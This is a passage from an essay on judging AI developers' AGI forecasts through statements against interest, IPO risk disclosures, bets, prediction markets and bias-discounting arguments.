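A forecast date that hurts its maker's interests is a sign that he believes it, but not that he has judged the technology correctly. The federal rule on statements that harm the speaker likewise requires only belief. A report from the New Jersey Courts quotes a legal handbook's stronger view that nobody would knowingly make such a statement "unless it were true", but that goes too far, because people can be sincerely wrong.

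To recognise a statement against interest, the listener also has to know whether the speaker gains from early or late dates, and AI developers have reasons to name either. Suppose she thinks an executive is equally likely to be the first one in the table or his mirror image, who gains from late dates. "Soon" should then raise her estimate only from 30 to about 37 per cent, and "not soon" should lower it only to about 24.

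Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors are weak evidence that it is worried, even though they seem to go against its interests. Companies selling shares have to disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Most companies would include such warnings whether or not they were worried.

A legal penalty deters false statements only if they can turn out to be false. Anthropic's prospectus is full of bold predictions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, and describes a coming "Powerful AI" that can outdo top human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The description gives no date, so no shareholder could show that it was overdue. The company also says that it "cannot assure you" it will achieve its purpose. A forecast is more informative if it names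 a date, a test and a judge, because the forecaster's reputation will then suffer on a known day if the forecast is wrong.

What a speaker tells people who must plan around the date is also useful evidence. If Corrin's founder tells investors that the battery will be ready in 2025 but tells her factory manager to hire staff in 2031, the manager has the better forecast. If she tells both of them 2025, she probably believes it. Executives now know that a court may publish their emails, so a confident private message is weaker evidence than it used to be. Spending is harder to fake, and so are decisions that involve a sacrifice, such as the developers' pauses in 2026.

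### Bets and prediction markets

A bet penalises exaggeration where the law doesn't. Suppose an executive tells the public that AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, but privately puts the chance at 30 per cent. If his critics ask him to back his words by paying 70p for a contract that pays £1 if AGI arrives by then, he should expect to lose 40p on each one he buys. He can refuse, but his refusal gives listeners some evidence that he doesn't believe his public forecast.

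Bets also make people put numbers on vague opinions. Marcus said there wasn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections. thezvi replied that he would bet against anybody who offered odds reflecting that level of confidence. If the true chance were 1 per cent, offering 50 to 1 would be profitable. thezvi also quotes a man called Charles, who had bet that Anthropic's revenue rate would not grow tenfold in 2026 and had written the money off. After the slower third quarter, Charles put his chance of winning at about 30 per cent.

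On a prediction market, many people trade such contracts, and the price serves as a rough probability. Anyone who thinks the price is biased can profit by correcting it. On 6 September the market Polymarket gave an 88.5 per cent chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 31 October, according to AllMind. On 28 October the Los Angeles Times still expected the listing the following month, and The Tech Portal reported the first day of trading in November. Even if the market's odds were right, a single miss like this would happen about one time in nine.

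Markets are much less reliable on distant dates. Suppose a contract that pays £1 if AGI arrives by 2045 costs 30p, and a trader is sure the chance is 40 per cent. Her expected return over nineteen years is about 1.5 per cent a year. A savings account would probably pay more, so she has little reason to buy, and the price stays wrong. Some people may also buy the contract as insurance. A translator who doubts that AGI is near might still bet on it because she would need the money if she were wrong.

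Even when the forecast date is near, a public bet can be too small to offset the incentive to predict an early date. If an executive owns shares worth $1 billion and predicting an early date raises their price by 1 per cent, he gains $10 million. He could lose a bet of $100,000 and still be $9.9 million ahead.

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to bet on, since nobody could collect if they came true. thezvi notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so you can't tell from their prices how likely investors think that is. Caplan and Yudkowsky got round the problem of collecting by having Caplan pay at the start, with Yudkowsky owing him double if people are still alive in 2030. This works for a small sum between two people who trust each other, but a small bet is little evidence of how much either would risk on his belief.

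### How discounting goes wrong

Most people discount only their opponents' claims. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers showed partisans a video about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral. Pro-Israel viewers thought it favoured the Palestinians, and pro-Palestinian viewers thought it favoured Israel. Alexander adds that anyone can invent a bias to explain any position, so people who want colonies on the Moon can be accused of technophilia and people who don't can be accused of hating novelty.

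People who dismiss AI companies' warnings can have interests of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Chinese state media called the company's warnings "a response to Chinese competition". They may be right about the motive, but China's government also has an interest in how those warnings are received. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears a "distraction", and he sells chips to the companies he was criticising. Anyone who discounts the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he owns shares in his company should discount Huang's view for the same reason.

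Alexander thinks a bias is worth raising if it is surprising, if somebody can quantify it, or if a less biased source is available. The bias of an AI executive who owns shares in his company meets none of these conditions. It was more useful to learn that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on when somebody declared AGI, because few people would have guessed it.

A listener can also correct for a bias that somebody else has already removed. In the signal-jamming example, Corrin's founder said 2029 so that investors would arrive at 2031. Suppose an analyst makes the usual correction and publishes 2031. A reader who remembers that founders exaggerate and adds two more years will plan for 2033. Similarly, the listener's 30 per cent may already reflect years of hearing executives say "soon". If so, the same executive's next interview should hardly change it.

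The worst mistake is to treat a discounted forecast as evidence for the opposite. In the table, hearing "soon" never lowers the listener's estimate below her initial 30 per cent, whoever the speaker is. That would happen only if the speaker were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, which is how Hahn and colleagues describe a liar. An executive with shares to sell doesn't fit that description, since a true early date would suit him at least as well as a false one. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a model in which an attack on a candidate can rationally strengthen a voter's good opinion of him, but only if the voter is suspicious in certain ways.

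Weak evidence is an exception. Another paper that Hahn co-wrote examines why faint praise can count against someone. If a reference says only that James is punctual and polite, the employer assumes that the writer would have mentioned anything better, and thinks less of him. Similarly, a developer that wants investors to expect AGI by 2030 has a strong reason to show its best evidence. If it offers only a slightly higher exam score, the listener may reasonably lower her estimate below 30 per cent. But she should do so only if she thinks the score is the best evidence it has, and the developer may well be hiding better results from rivals.
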